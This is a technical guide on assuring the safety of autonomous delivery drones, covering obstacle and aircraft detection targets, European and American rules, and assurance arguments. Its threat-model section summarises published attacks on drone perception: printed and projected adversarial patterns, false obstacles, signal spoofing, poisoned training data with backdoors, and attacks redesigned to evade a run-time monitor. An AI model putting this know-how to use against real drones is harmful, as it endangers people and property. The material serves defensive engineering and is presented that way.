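Excluding the site removes the dependence on the network. But somebody has to know about the wire to exclude the site, so exclusion needs much the same survey as mapping. The survey can be less exact, because a person who spots a cable over a garden can rule the garden out without measuring the cable's height.

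Many operators will want a mixture, such as cruising fast on a surveyed route above the cables, then descending slowly at sites that have passed an inspection. The operating domain should specify whichever choice they make, because evidence that a network is good enough at 3 m/s over inspected gardens does not show that it is good enough under other conditions.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

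Stopping distance is little help in setting detection requirements for light aircraft, because an aircraft keeps approaching after the drone has stopped. Collisions between aircraft are too rare to count easily, so engineers count near mid-air collisions instead. Detect-and-avoid standards usually define one as an encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically at the same time. Most such encounters end without contact, especially when one of the aircraft is a small drone.

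The usual measure of an avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it does more harm than good. Developers estimate the ratio by running the same simulated encounters with and without the system.

The delivery-drone simulations by Callari and colleagues are an example, although they counted collisions rather than near mid-air collisions. There were 980 collisions without avoidance. Their better steering rule left 25 of these and caused 9 new ones, so the ratio is 34/980, or about 0.035. The 9 new collisions belong in the total because leaving them out would make the system look safer than it is.

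Poor detection can undo good steering. If a drone detects a fraction p of aircraft in time, and achieves a ratio r against those, its overall ratio is:

(1 − p) + p × r

With r at 0.035 and p at 80%, the overall ratio is about 0.23, and aircraft that the drone never detects account for nearly all of it. The formula assumes that the drone misses dangerous aircraft no more often than harmless ones. A camera may miss dangerous aircraft more often, because an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the image, and some detectors use movement between frames to find aircraft.

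"In time" also needs a number. Suppose the drone flies at 15 m/s towards a light aircraft approaching at 50 m/s, so the gap closes at 65 m/s. The drone takes 2 s to confirm the detection and start moving, then descends at 4 m/s, so it needs another 7.5 s to get 30 m below the aircraft. In those 9.5 s the gap shrinks by about 620 m. If the drone first detects the aircraft at 400 m, it has only about 6 s, which is too little time to descend 30 m.

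ASTM F3442, ASTM International's standard for detect and avoid, limits the risk ratio. It covers drones up to 25 ft (7.6 m) across that fly below 100 knots at low altitude, and is meant to protect crewed aircraft. The ratio may be at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and at most 0.30 against those that do not. Broadcasting aircraft have the stricter limit but are easier to detect, because a radio broadcast usually reaches the drone long before a camera could pick out the aircraft. To meet these limits, a drone that steers as well as the one in the simulations would need to detect about 85% of broadcasting aircraft and 73% of the others in time.

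The standard also sets looser limits, 0.40 and 0.50, for how often an aircraft comes within 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically of the drone. This larger zone matters because the pilot of a crewed aircraft may swerve on seeing a drone pass 200 m away, even if the two were not going to collide.

### Europe's targets depend on the airspace

A drone over a remote forest rarely meets another aircraft, so it can be safe with weaker detection than a drone near an airport. European regulators account for this in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for the EU's "specific" category of drone flights, which generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025 and included it in the June 2026 edition of its consolidated drone rules.

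EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives an overall goal of fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by looking out. Where air traffic controllers separate the traffic, the goal is one per billion flight hours.

Operators don't have to prove those rates directly. They first find the air risk class of the planned flight from its altitude, whether controllers manage the airspace, whether an airport is near, and whether the ground below is urban or rural. Restricting the flight to certain times or places can lower the class. SORA then sets a requirement for "tactical mitigation", meaning whatever keeps the drone away from other aircraft once it is flying. SORA's Annex D expresses this requirement as a risk ratio.

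| Air risk class after restrictions | Chance of meeting a crewed aircraft | Tactical requirement | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | Extremely low | None | None |
| ARC-b | Low but not negligible | Low | 0.66 |
| ARC-c | Moderate | Medium | 0.33 |
| ARC-d | High | High | 0.1 |

A risk ratio means little without the encounter rate. Suppose a drone with no avoidance system would have one near mid-air collision every 10,000 hours, and one in a hundred of these would be an actual collision. That makes one collision per million hours, ten times the goal for uncontrolled airspace. A risk ratio of 0.1 would just meet the goal, while a ratio of 0.33 would leave the rate at more than three times the goal. The operator could then improve detection or, often more easily, fly where there are fewer aircraft.

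A team can also begin flight tests this way before it has proved its detect-and-avoid system. Reserved airspace can count as ARC-a, which has no tactical requirement. For tactical mitigation in any class, EASA accepts flying within the remote pilot's sight or posting observers who watch the sky and warn the pilot. It assumes an observer cannot spot traffic beyond about 3.7 km, and it wants the warning to reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. A light aircraft at 50 m/s covers 750 m in 15 seconds, so a slow radio call can use up about a fifth of the 3.7 km.

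For ARC-b flights below 500 ft, EASA expects the drone to avoid aircraft mostly by descending rapidly to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. This makes sense for avoiding aircraft, but there are wires and trees at that height. In the February 2025 test in Oregon, an MK30 descended to avoid a drone above it and hit a cart. A developer who uses a fast descent to meet the aircraft target therefore also has to apply the stopping formula to the descent, using the descent speed and the sensor that faces the ground.

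### The American rule is still pending

In the United States, an operator currently needs an FAA waiver or exemption to fly BVLOS and must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Most of these waivers relied on receiving the ADS-B position broadcasts of other aircraft.

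The FAA proposed a general rule on 7 August 2025 to replace these case-by-case approvals. It would add Part 108 to the regulations to cover drone operations, and Part 146 to cover companies that provide supporting services (AIN, 2026). The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July but did not make the contents public (Harrison, 2026). A 2024 law gives the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule. AVweb's report on that deadline described the rule as still under review.

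The most disputed part of the proposal is right of way. Small drones must currently yield to every other aircraft. The proposal would in some cases give a drone that broadcasts its position right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not. The crewed aircraft would keep priority when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the original comments addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this subject and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

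Supporters of the change can argue that the alternatives to ADS-B are weak. People in the industry told GAO that cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, that microphones pick up wind and traffic, and that ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. If drones cannot reliably detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast, asking its pilot to carry a cheap transmitter may seem a small burden for a large gain in safety.

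In a 2023 letter to the FAA, pilots' groups argued that every drone should be able to detect aircraft with or without ADS-B. Gliders and ultralights may have no electrical system to power the equipment, and some pilots worry that the authorities would use the broadcasts to track them. The FAA wants to allow a cheap portable device, but when it earlier wrote a performance standard for a similar, simple beacon, no manufacturer had produced one by the time of GAO's review, partly because of the development cost.

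More basically, a pilot can only yield to a drone they have noticed. FAA rules mostly keep drones from broadcasting on ADS-B because they could overload the frequency. Drones do broadcast an identity signal, Remote ID, but the FAA didn't design it for pilots and its range varies greatly between devices, so pilots have to rely on eyesight. EASA allows a remote pilot to treat a multirotor 1 m across as within sight only up to 347 m away, and an aircraft at 50 m/s covers that distance in 7 seconds. A pilot in a cockpit doesn't know where to look, so they may well not see the drone until it is closer.

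In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without the equipment should yield to drones. The FAA itself told GAO that this recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military flights with permission to switch it off. The agency's own proposal nevertheless contains a similar rule, though the exceptions limit it. The pilots have the stronger argument on safety, because a right-of-way rule can settle who was at fault after a collision but can prevent one only if somebody detects the other aircraft.

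An assessor should therefore count every crewed aircraft in the risk ratio, whether or not the drone has to give way to it. If a quarter of the aircraft that a drone might hit don't broadcast, and the drone detects only those that do, its overall ratio cannot fall below 0.25, however well it avoids the rest. It would also fail the ASTM limit for non-broadcasting aircraft, because its ratio against those is 1.

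GAO mainly criticized the FAA's longer-term planning. The FAA wants all airspace users to share their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035, and says this requires a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not decided who would do what or set technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Developers planning test flights in the next year or two will therefore need to design for an airspace in which some aircraft still don't share their positions electronically.

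### Why wires and cranes have no target of their own

Amazon could not have used these figures to determine how reliably an MK30 must detect a cable. ASTM F3442 concerns crewed aircraft, and GAO says the proposed American requirement is to detect and avoid other aircraft. SORA's air risk classes cover only collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. EASA leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision.

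One of EASA's examples of airspace that can qualify as ARC-a is very low altitude close to obstacles, where crewed aircraft generally don't fly. A drone there may need no system for avoiding aircraft, but it still has to avoid the obstacles, and SORA has no risk ratio for that like the one it has for aircraft.

This is partly because the harms SORA counts are deaths among uninvolved people on the ground or in the air. Hitting a crewed aircraft directly endangers the people in it, whereas hitting a cable kills somebody only if the drone or the cable then falls on them. It is also harder to set a standard for detecting wires. Regulators can use years of radar tracks to describe typical encounters between aircraft, but nobody has published a comparable record of how often drones come close to cables.

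SORA limits wire strikes indirectly, through its rules on ground risk. Its goal is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It combines ground and air risk into a level from I to VI, and higher levels require a lower rate of loss of control. At level IV, EASA gives the limit as one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. A drone that hits a wire and falls has lost control, so a developer can derive a maximum miss rate from this limit.

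Suppose that the developer allots a tenth of the limit to wire strikes, or one per 100,000 hours. The drone makes four deliveries an hour, and on one delivery in a hundred it would hit a wire unless it detected the wire and reacted. That makes 0.04 dangerous encounters an hour. The highest acceptable probability of failing to avoid the wire is then:

0.00001 / 0.04 = 0.00025

The drone can fail at most once in 4,000 encounters, counting late detections and bad manoeuvres as well as missed cables. This is demanding for a network that must detect a cable less than a pixel wide. If the operator inspects the sites and excludes those with cables, so that only one delivery in 10,000 leads to such an encounter, the drone can fail up to once in 40. Inspecting gardens could therefore relax the requirement on the network a hundredfold, which is probably more than a developer could gain by retraining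 it.

The encounter rate is the weak point of the calculation, because an operator has to estimate it by surveying a sample of real delivery sites. The choice of a tenth is also a judgement, and a regulator may want reasons for it. Meeting the figure is a separate problem, and EASA is addressing evidence about neural networks in its work on machine learning.

Even a drone that met this target could do damage that SORA doesn't cover. The Waco strike hurt nobody, but it cut an internet cable. EASA says that damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate risk assessment, done with the organisations responsible for that infrastructure. An operator flying near power lines would have to ask the electricity company what strike rate it would accept, which may be much lower than one per 100,000 hours.

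## Identifying who could attack the perception system

The miss rates so far assume that a drone meets wires and aircraft by chance, but someone who knows which kind of cable the network misses can hang one in the drone's path. Security analysis therefore starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access.

### Listing functions and attackers

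*Airworthiness cybersecurity of remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS)* (2026), from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, sets out a method for assessing the cybersecurity of small drones. A team lists the drone's functions and every flow of data into or between them, then checks each function against six kinds of threat, abbreviated as STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that an action took place), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions the attacker shouldn't have). If losing a function would be hazardous or catastrophic, the team chooses protections, verifies that they work and records the result.

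CASA's table of functions includes the satellite receiver, the radio link and the parachute, but not obstacle sensors or neural networks, so a drone with learned perception needs extra rows. CASA also puts the most emphasis on functions with outside connections, such as radio links. A camera has no such connection, but anyone in front of it can influence what it records. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) fills part of this gap by treating the training data, its labels and the network's outputs as separate things to protect.

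Next come the attackers. For the imagined delivery drone from the hazard table, the threat model might include:

- A thief who wants the parcel or the drone. The thief knows nothing about the network but can choose where the drone goes by placing an order.
- A resident who wants the flights to stop and would be satisfied with any disruption.
- A skilled attacker who has studied the drone's software. Anyone can buy a consumer drone and take it apart, but a delivery drone that only its operator owns is harder to get hold of, unless one crashes nearby.
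- An employee or supplier who can change the training data or the software, and so affect every drone in the fleet.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the network and "black-box" if the attacker knows nothing about it.

### What an attacker can reach

Anyone who can place an adversarial input where the drone's cameras will record it could attack the perception system. An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a neural network err. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed texture that makes an object blend into the background when a network estimates depth from two cameras. The texture caused a self-driving system to miss obstacles and produce faulty paths. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for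 Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light onto objects and made parts of them vanish from a single-camera depth estimate. Neither result comes from a drone in flight. The usual protections are adding a second sensor that works differently, such as radar, and training the network on manipulated examples, which helps most against similar manipulations.

An attacker can also interfere with the drone's sensors, usually from close by, for instance by shining light into a camera lens. Attacks on other sensors can disrupt perception too. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) includes a drone example in which electromagnetic interference distorts the gyroscope's readings. This makes the drone unstable, and the instability causes errors in its image processing. Shielding helps, as do checks that detect a blinded camera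 or compare one sensor with another.

Satellite positioning is vulnerable because the signals are weak and the civilian ones are unencrypted. An attacker with a transmitter in range can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The drone's cameras still measure the distance to whatever they detect, so these attacks mainly weaken protections that rely on the map. If the drone's position estimate is wrong by 15 m, so is the relative position of every wire it knows only from the map. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) lists onboard checks that compare motion sensors with navigation data. These checks catch a sudden jump more easily than a slow drift. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) suggests receivers that use several satellite systems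 and frequencies, but warns that effective protection is difficult.

The radio link between drone and pilot often shares its frequencies with Wi-Fi. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that jamming tools are readily available and that losing the link can make a drone hover, fly home or land. A drone forced to land may come down over unsurveyed ground, with only its own sensors to detect obstacles such as cables. If the link lacks authentication, an attacker may also be able to send commands. Encryption and authentication protect against false commands, and frequency hopping makes jamming harder, though some jammers can adapt to it. These measures don't protect against false ADS-B broadcasts, which reach the drone through a separate receiver.

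Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained network makes errors. The attacker needs access to the dataset but not to a drone. Mauri and Damiani explain that deleting examples, adding false ones or changing labels can all shift what a network learns. A poisoned network may miss more obstacles in general, or it may have a backdoor, which means it works normally until a particular marking appears in the image. Ordinary tests can easily overlook a backdoor because their images don't contain the marking.

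*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) attributes data poisoning to a lack of data validation. The CAA suggests auditing where datasets come from and how the network was trained, but in 2025 it thought it was too early to recommend much beyond a thorough assessment. The CAA (2026) has since issued a third version of its guidance. A test set that the data supplier has never handled protects well against general poisoning, but less well against a backdoor.

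Finally, an attacker can change the trained model or its updates. *SoK*, a 2026 review of attacks on unmanned vehicles by Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, points out that crews often load software through cables, memory sticks and short-range wireless links that they trust. The same channels carry routes and geofences, so an attacker who controls a maintenance laptop could alter those as well as the model. An attacker who controls the update server could reach the whole fleet.

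The main protection is a digital signature, which lets the drone reject files that the developer hasn't approved. In a further check called attestation, the drone provides evidence of which software it is running. But a signature shows only who approved a file, so it doesn't protect against a network that the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data and then signed.

### False obstacles

To cause a crash by hiding an obstacle, an attacker needs a real one in the drone's path. But an attacker can create a false obstacle wherever they can reach the drone's sensors, and the drone's own avoidance software then makes the dangerous movement. For example, a nonexistent aircraft on ADS-B could make the drone descend into a power line. Even a drone that stops may hover until its battery runs low and then land where a thief can reach it.

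*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that projecting light at a real drone's pair of depth cameras can create false obstacles. The light made the drone's software match features that didn't belong together and calculate a distance to an object that didn't exist. The attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. A DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 stopped suddenly or drifted away from the false obstacle, although the researchers had no access to its hardware, software or images. They assumed the avoidance system would override the pilot, so pushing the stick forward would not have helped.

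The experiment shows that an attacker can use a drone's safety system to steer it. However, the experiment is five years old and the attack exploits the way two images are matched, so the results may not apply to a current depth network.

A second sensor helps protect against either hidden or false obstacles, depending on how the drone combines the two sensors' reports. If the drone reacts when either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a crane but only one to create a false obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses these requirements and also weakens ordinary safety, since a thin cable may show up on only one sensor. A designer could make the drone slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and swerve only when both do, which limits the harm from a false obstacle without ignoring a real one that only one sensor detects.

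### FlyTrap: drawing a drone in with an umbrella

More recent physical evidence comes from target tracking, a different function in which a drone follows a chosen person at a set distance. A network draws a box around the person in each image. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with patterns printed on umbrellas. When the person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone, the network's box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone approaches. Each movement changes the drone's next image, so the researchers designed one version to keep working as the drone gets nearer.

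The team first attacked networks they knew in full, using a drone they had built. For safety, a person walked forward carrying the drone until the box returned to its original size. The team tested seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m. With the version designed for a continuing approach, the drone came within 0.5 m in every trial, against both networks they tried it on. But carrying the drone leaves out its momentum, its delays and any other software that might have stopped it, so these results don't give a success rate for real flights.

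The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose networks they didn't know, ten times each. Only one of their umbrellas worked on these.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (counted as a crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 6 of 10 |
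| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 8 of 10 |

The team also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after drawing it closer. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracker in ways that the Neo and the HoverAir do not. Part of the difference may also be due to the Mini 4 Pro starting much further away. Ten flights give only a rough estimate, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

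The pattern worked much better when the attacker knew the network. On a measure of how far the pattern shrank the box in recorded video, the version designed for a continuing approach averaged 53.6% against the networks it was made for and 4.0% against other networks. A simpler version scored 13.1% against other networks, and the umbrella that worked on the commercial drones used this simpler kind of pattern.

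One defence, PercepGuard, raises an alarm when a tracked object's movement doesn't fit the class the object has been assigned. It caught an average of 60.7% of the original attacks, but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the attack pattern to evade it. The same could happen to a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the drone in flight. Its detection rate against attackers who don't know about it may be a very poor guide to its rate against those who do.

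UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, announced the findings in February and said the team had informed DJI and HoverAir. In the announcement, Xie questioned the use of autonomous drones in public if seizing control of them is that easy. The experiments showed less control than that, since the umbrella holder could draw in a drone that was already following them but couldn't send it anywhere else.

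FlyTrap provides evidence that a printed object can change how a commercial drone flies, outdoors and without access to its software. However, it attacks target tracking rather than obstacle avoidance. The imagined delivery drone doesn't follow people, so opening an umbrella under it wouldn't have this effect. The experiment also doesn't measure how often an avoidance network would miss a disguised cable.

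### Ranking the threats

A team has to decide which threats to address first. The CAA's template scores each threat by multiplying its probability rating by its impact rating, both before and after protections are added. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes a team in which a security engineer rated how likely each attack was and a system architect rated its impact. Splitting the ratings this way makes it harder for one person's bias towards a threat to raise both.

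The table below rates attacks on the imagined delivery drone before any protection is added. It uses feasibility instead of probability because nobody has good figures for how often people attempt these attacks. A feasibility of 3 means the attack needs cheap equipment and little skill, 2 means it needs specialist skill or equipment, and 1 means it needs inside access or detailed knowledge of the network. A consequence of 1 means a failed delivery, 2 means one drone may crash, and 3 means many may crash.

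| Threat | Feasibility | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radio link or satellite signals | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Net or thrown object during a delivery | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| False satellite position | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| False obstacle made with light | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Poisoned training data | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Malicious update | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pattern that hides a real obstacle | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These ratings are judgements, and others would choose differently. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* rates satellite spoofing against a drone as highly feasible, which would raise the spoofing score in this table to 6. The table uses a lower rating because the CAA considers spoofing harder than jamming.

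Multiplying the scores also hides how much damage an attack could do. Poisoned data scores half as much as a net, even though it could bring down a fleet and a net catches only one drone. A sensible rule is to require protection against any attack with a consequence score of 3, whatever its total.

The feasibility of an attack can also change suddenly, unlike the rate of wire strikes in calm weather. If somebody published a pattern that worked against this drone's network, anyone with a printer could use it, and the score in the last row would rise from 2 to 6. A team therefore has to review its threat model whenever new research or a leak appears, even if the drone hasn't changed.

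### Wouldn't a net be easier?

A sceptic could argue from the table that attackers have little reason to target a neural network when easier attacks are available. The CAA describes jamming as fairly easy for an attacker and difficult for an operator to prevent. A delivery drone hovering a few metres above a garden is within range of a net gun or a well-thrown stone. By contrast, FlyTrap needed a research team, only one of its several umbrellas worked, and it never brought the most capable of the three drones within half a metre.

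This objection is convincing for the thief and the resident, who want a result and have no reason to prefer a clever method. The published evidence for attacks on drone networks also comes mainly from researchers, and none of the official findings on the MK30 crashes mentions an attacker. Records may improve if the proposed American BVLOS rule takes effect. According to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*, the rule would require operators to report cybersecurity incidents that cause a loss of control.

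But an attacker can't always use a net instead of attacking perception. Xie and colleagues put the range of a net gun at about 9 m, so it can't reach a drone following someone from 12 m away until the umbrella draws the drone closer. A net gun also can't reach a delivery drone cruising at 60 m, but false positioning signals could still affect that drone.

The drone can also usually detect jamming. When it loses the link, it can switch to a response that its developers have planned and tested. If the network reports a clear path where there is a crane, the drone has no such warning and flies on at full speed. An attacker who wants a crash to look like an accident might accept a good deal of extra work to fool the network. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9% found the umbrella's pattern suspicious.

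The objection barely applies to poisoned data and malicious updates. Attackers who use these methods don't need to be near the drone, and one success could affect every aircraft that receives the compromised network.

A team preparing its first flight tests should still address the cheap attacks first. The drone needs a safe response to losing its link or its satellite position even if nobody attacks it, because both losses can also happen by accident. On a fenced test range with no public nearby, the team can reasonably leave most work on printed patterns until later. It can't postpone checking the training data and the update process, because the fence doesn't protect against a network that was poisoned before it reached the range.

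## Writing the assurance argument and gathering evidence about the network

By this stage a team has a hazard table, some required detection distances and a ranked list of threats. Whoever approves the first flight test has to judge whether these fit together. For example, the hazard table might list site inspections as the protection against thin cables, while the inspection form has no box for cables. An assurance case links the documents in one argument, which makes such gaps easier to find.

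### From the top claim to the evidence

The argument starts with a top claim, the statement that the team wants others to accept. "The drone is safe" is too vague to support with evidence. A usable top claim would be "The drone is acceptably safe and secure for test deliveries to inspected gardens, in daylight and dry weather, with wind below 8 m/s." Most of that sentence describes the operating domain, which belongs in the claim because daylight tests don't show that the drone can fly safely at night. The team also needs to define "acceptably", such as by using the earlier example's limit of one wire strike per 100,000 flight hours.

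The team then divides the top claim into subclaims, usually one for each hazard and threat. It keeps dividing until a test result, a calculation or an inspection record can support each subclaim directly. At every step a reviewer checks whether the subclaims are true and whether together they are enough to prove the claim above them.

Defeaters go into the argument alongside the evidence. Each should be specific enough to check, such as "The test images contain no white cables". "The network might fail" is too general to act on. The team can respond to the white-cable defeater by testing the network on white cables, showing that cable colour makes no difference, or excluding gardens with white cables. It can also accept the remaining risk, as long as it records who accepted it and why.

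Engineers often draw the assurance argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used standard, has separate shapes for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. For a small argument, a table or an indented outline works too.

### One branch in full

One subclaim for the imagined delivery drone would be that it detects fixed obstacles in time. At 3 m/s, the stopping formula required detection from 4.7 m away. Over inspected gardens, the drone could fail to avoid a cable at most once in 40 dangerous encounters. Suppose the team allots one failure in 50 to detection and one in 200 to bad manoeuvres, which together make one in 40. The full claim is then:

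*When descending or climbing at up to 3 m/s at an inspected site, the drone detects any fixed obstacle at least 10 mm thick from at least 4.7 m away, and fails to do so in at most one dangerous encounter in 50.*

The table sets out an argument for it, with one defeater for each subclaim. A real case would have several.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can stop within 4.7 m | Stopping formula; braking tests | The tests used a light parcel | Repeat with the heaviest parcel and strongest permitted wind |
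| A camera covers every direction of travel | Drawings of each camera's view; a target moved around the parked drone | The parcel blocks part of the downward view | Add a camera where the parcel can't block it |
| The network detects the obstacle from 4.7 m | Test results by obstacle, background and light | All the test cables were black | Test white and grey cables |
| The autopilot starts to respond within 0.3 s | Timing logs from the onboard computer | The computer slows down when hot | Repeat at the highest permitted temperature |
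| The drone remembers the obstacle until it has passed it | Closed-loop tests with obstacles that leave the camera's view | Position drift moves the obstacle on the map | Check the map against the latest depth readings |
| The site is within the operating domain | Inspection record; weather limits | A resident puts up a clothesline after the inspection | Ask the resident on the day; record the remaining risk |

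The subclaim about remembering the obstacle is easy to leave out. A reviewer could notice that it's missing by trying to imagine a crash in which all the other subclaims are true. For example, the drone might detect a cable to one side, turn so that the cable leaves the camera's view, and then plan a path back through it. Because that crash is possible, the other five subclaims don't prove the main claim, however good the evidence for each one is.

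The team also needs enough tests to support the failure limit in the network's subclaim. If the true failure rate were one in 50, the probability of no failures in *n* independent encounters would be 0.98 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% at 149 encounters, so the team would need 149 encounters without a failure to support the limit with 95% confidence, or more if blocked cameras and slow computers account for some of the allowed failures. Over uninspected gardens, where the earlier limit was one failure in 4,000, it would need nearly 12,000. The encounters must be independent, so the team cannot count 149 frames of one cable as 149 encounters.

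### What the published methods add

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) helps with the network's row of the table. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a standard structure with blanks to fill in.

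At the requirements stage, the team might translate "detects a 10 mm cable from 4.7 m" into "marks any cable at least two pixels wide, at any brightness within stated limits". It must then argue that a network meeting the pixel requirement would also meet the distance requirement. If verification shows that the network misses cables in front of hedges, the team goes back to the requirements or collects more data. AMLAS mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples before they go into service, so it fits a depth network or an object detector better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

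*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion method that covers the whole aircraft. It splits the top claim into one about operation inside the intended operating domain and another about operation outside it. A drone needs both claims because jamming could force it to land in a garden that nobody has inspected. The team must then show that the drone detects when it has left its operating domain and takes the least dangerous action available.

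SACE also marks places where the writer must justify the inputs to the argument, such as the list of hazards. It works down through the levels of the design until it reaches the network, where AMLAS takes over. It assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It covers only work before deployment, and only individual systems, not several that collaborate.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has published templates that cover some of what happens after deployment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, includes a template for a system that changes over time and another for a learned component supervised by a safety monitor. The first kind would have been relevant to the MK30 update of December 2024.

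A monitor changes what the team has to prove about the network. If the network misses one cable in 50 and the monitor catches nine in ten of those misses, the drone misses one in 500. But the team has to measure the monitor's catch rate on cables that the network missed, because a monitor using the same camera might catch nine in ten cables overall and almost none of the ones the network missed.

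*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central to its method. The team building a case keeps looking for credible reasons to doubt it, and either answers each one or records it as a remaining risk. A reviewer can then see the objections the team considered as well as the final argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a good network would pass a test on thick cables against clear sky 99% of the time, and a bad network, which cannot detect thin cables, would pass it 95% of the time. The good network is only 1.04 times as likely to pass as the bad one, so a pass is very weak evidence. On thin cables in front of trees, the good network might pass 90% of the time and the bad one 5%. The good network is 18 times as likely to pass that test, so the team should run it first.

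The methods are compatible, so a small team could take the overall structure of its argument from SACE, use AMLAS for the network, borrow Adelard's templates for monitors and updates, and look for defeaters throughout.

### Re-examining the safety claims under attack

A safety argument that accounts only for accidents can fail when someone deliberately tries to cause one. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) discusses how security would change an existing safety case, including its assumptions about suppliers and about threats that grow after deployment. In this approach, the team re-examines every safety claim under its threat model instead of leaving security to a separate document.

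Most of the detection branch looks weaker after this. The limit of one failure in 50 is an average over the cables the drone happens to meet, so it doesn't hold if a thief chooses the cable. The thief can also put up the cable after the site inspection. An attacker who floods the onboard computer with radio messages may delay its response beyond 0.3 s. If one supplier provided both the training and the test images, a poisoned network could pass every test.

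The team has to replace the average with a claim about a particular attacker, such as "a thief without access to the network cannot hide a cable from the drone", because more tests on ordinary cables would not fix the original claim. This claim may be impossible to prove. A claim about consequences is often easier to support, for example that nobody stands close enough to the delivery point to be hurt if the drone falls.

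Security measures can also make accidents more likely. Authenticating every sensor message takes time, and the branch allows only 0.3 s for the whole response. A lock that blocks the pilot after several failed logins could also block an emergency landing command. The team therefore has to repeat its timing and emergency tests with the security measures switched on.

In *Assurer la sécurité de l'architecture logicielle en utilisant des modèles d'argumentation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toulouse, Zeroual (2024) models a security case for a drone that avoids other drones. The drone uses a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, in which a neural network chooses a turn from measurements such as the intruder's distance and angle. In the attack scenario, the network normally chooses the right turn but chooses the wrong one for certain approach angles.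 An attacker who knows one of these angles flies at the drone from that direction and causes a collision.

The top claim is that the software architecture is secure at a stated assurance level. It rests on six requirements:

- The sensor data are genuine and unaltered.
- The components stay available.
- Nobody can read data in transit without permission.
- The software components are authentic.
- Attackers cannot use false inputs to make the network plan a wrong path.
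- Attackers cannot work out the network's structure or function by observing its outputs.

The case uses a theorem prover, software that checks logical proofs, for the first four. It addresses false inputs with a mathematical analysis of the network, and copying of the network with a monitor that looks for suspicious queries.

Zeroual's thesis shows clearly how a threat leads to a requirement, a protection and a kind of evidence. But it has sample file paths where a real case would have results. It therefore demonstrates how to build a security case but does not establish that this drone is secure.

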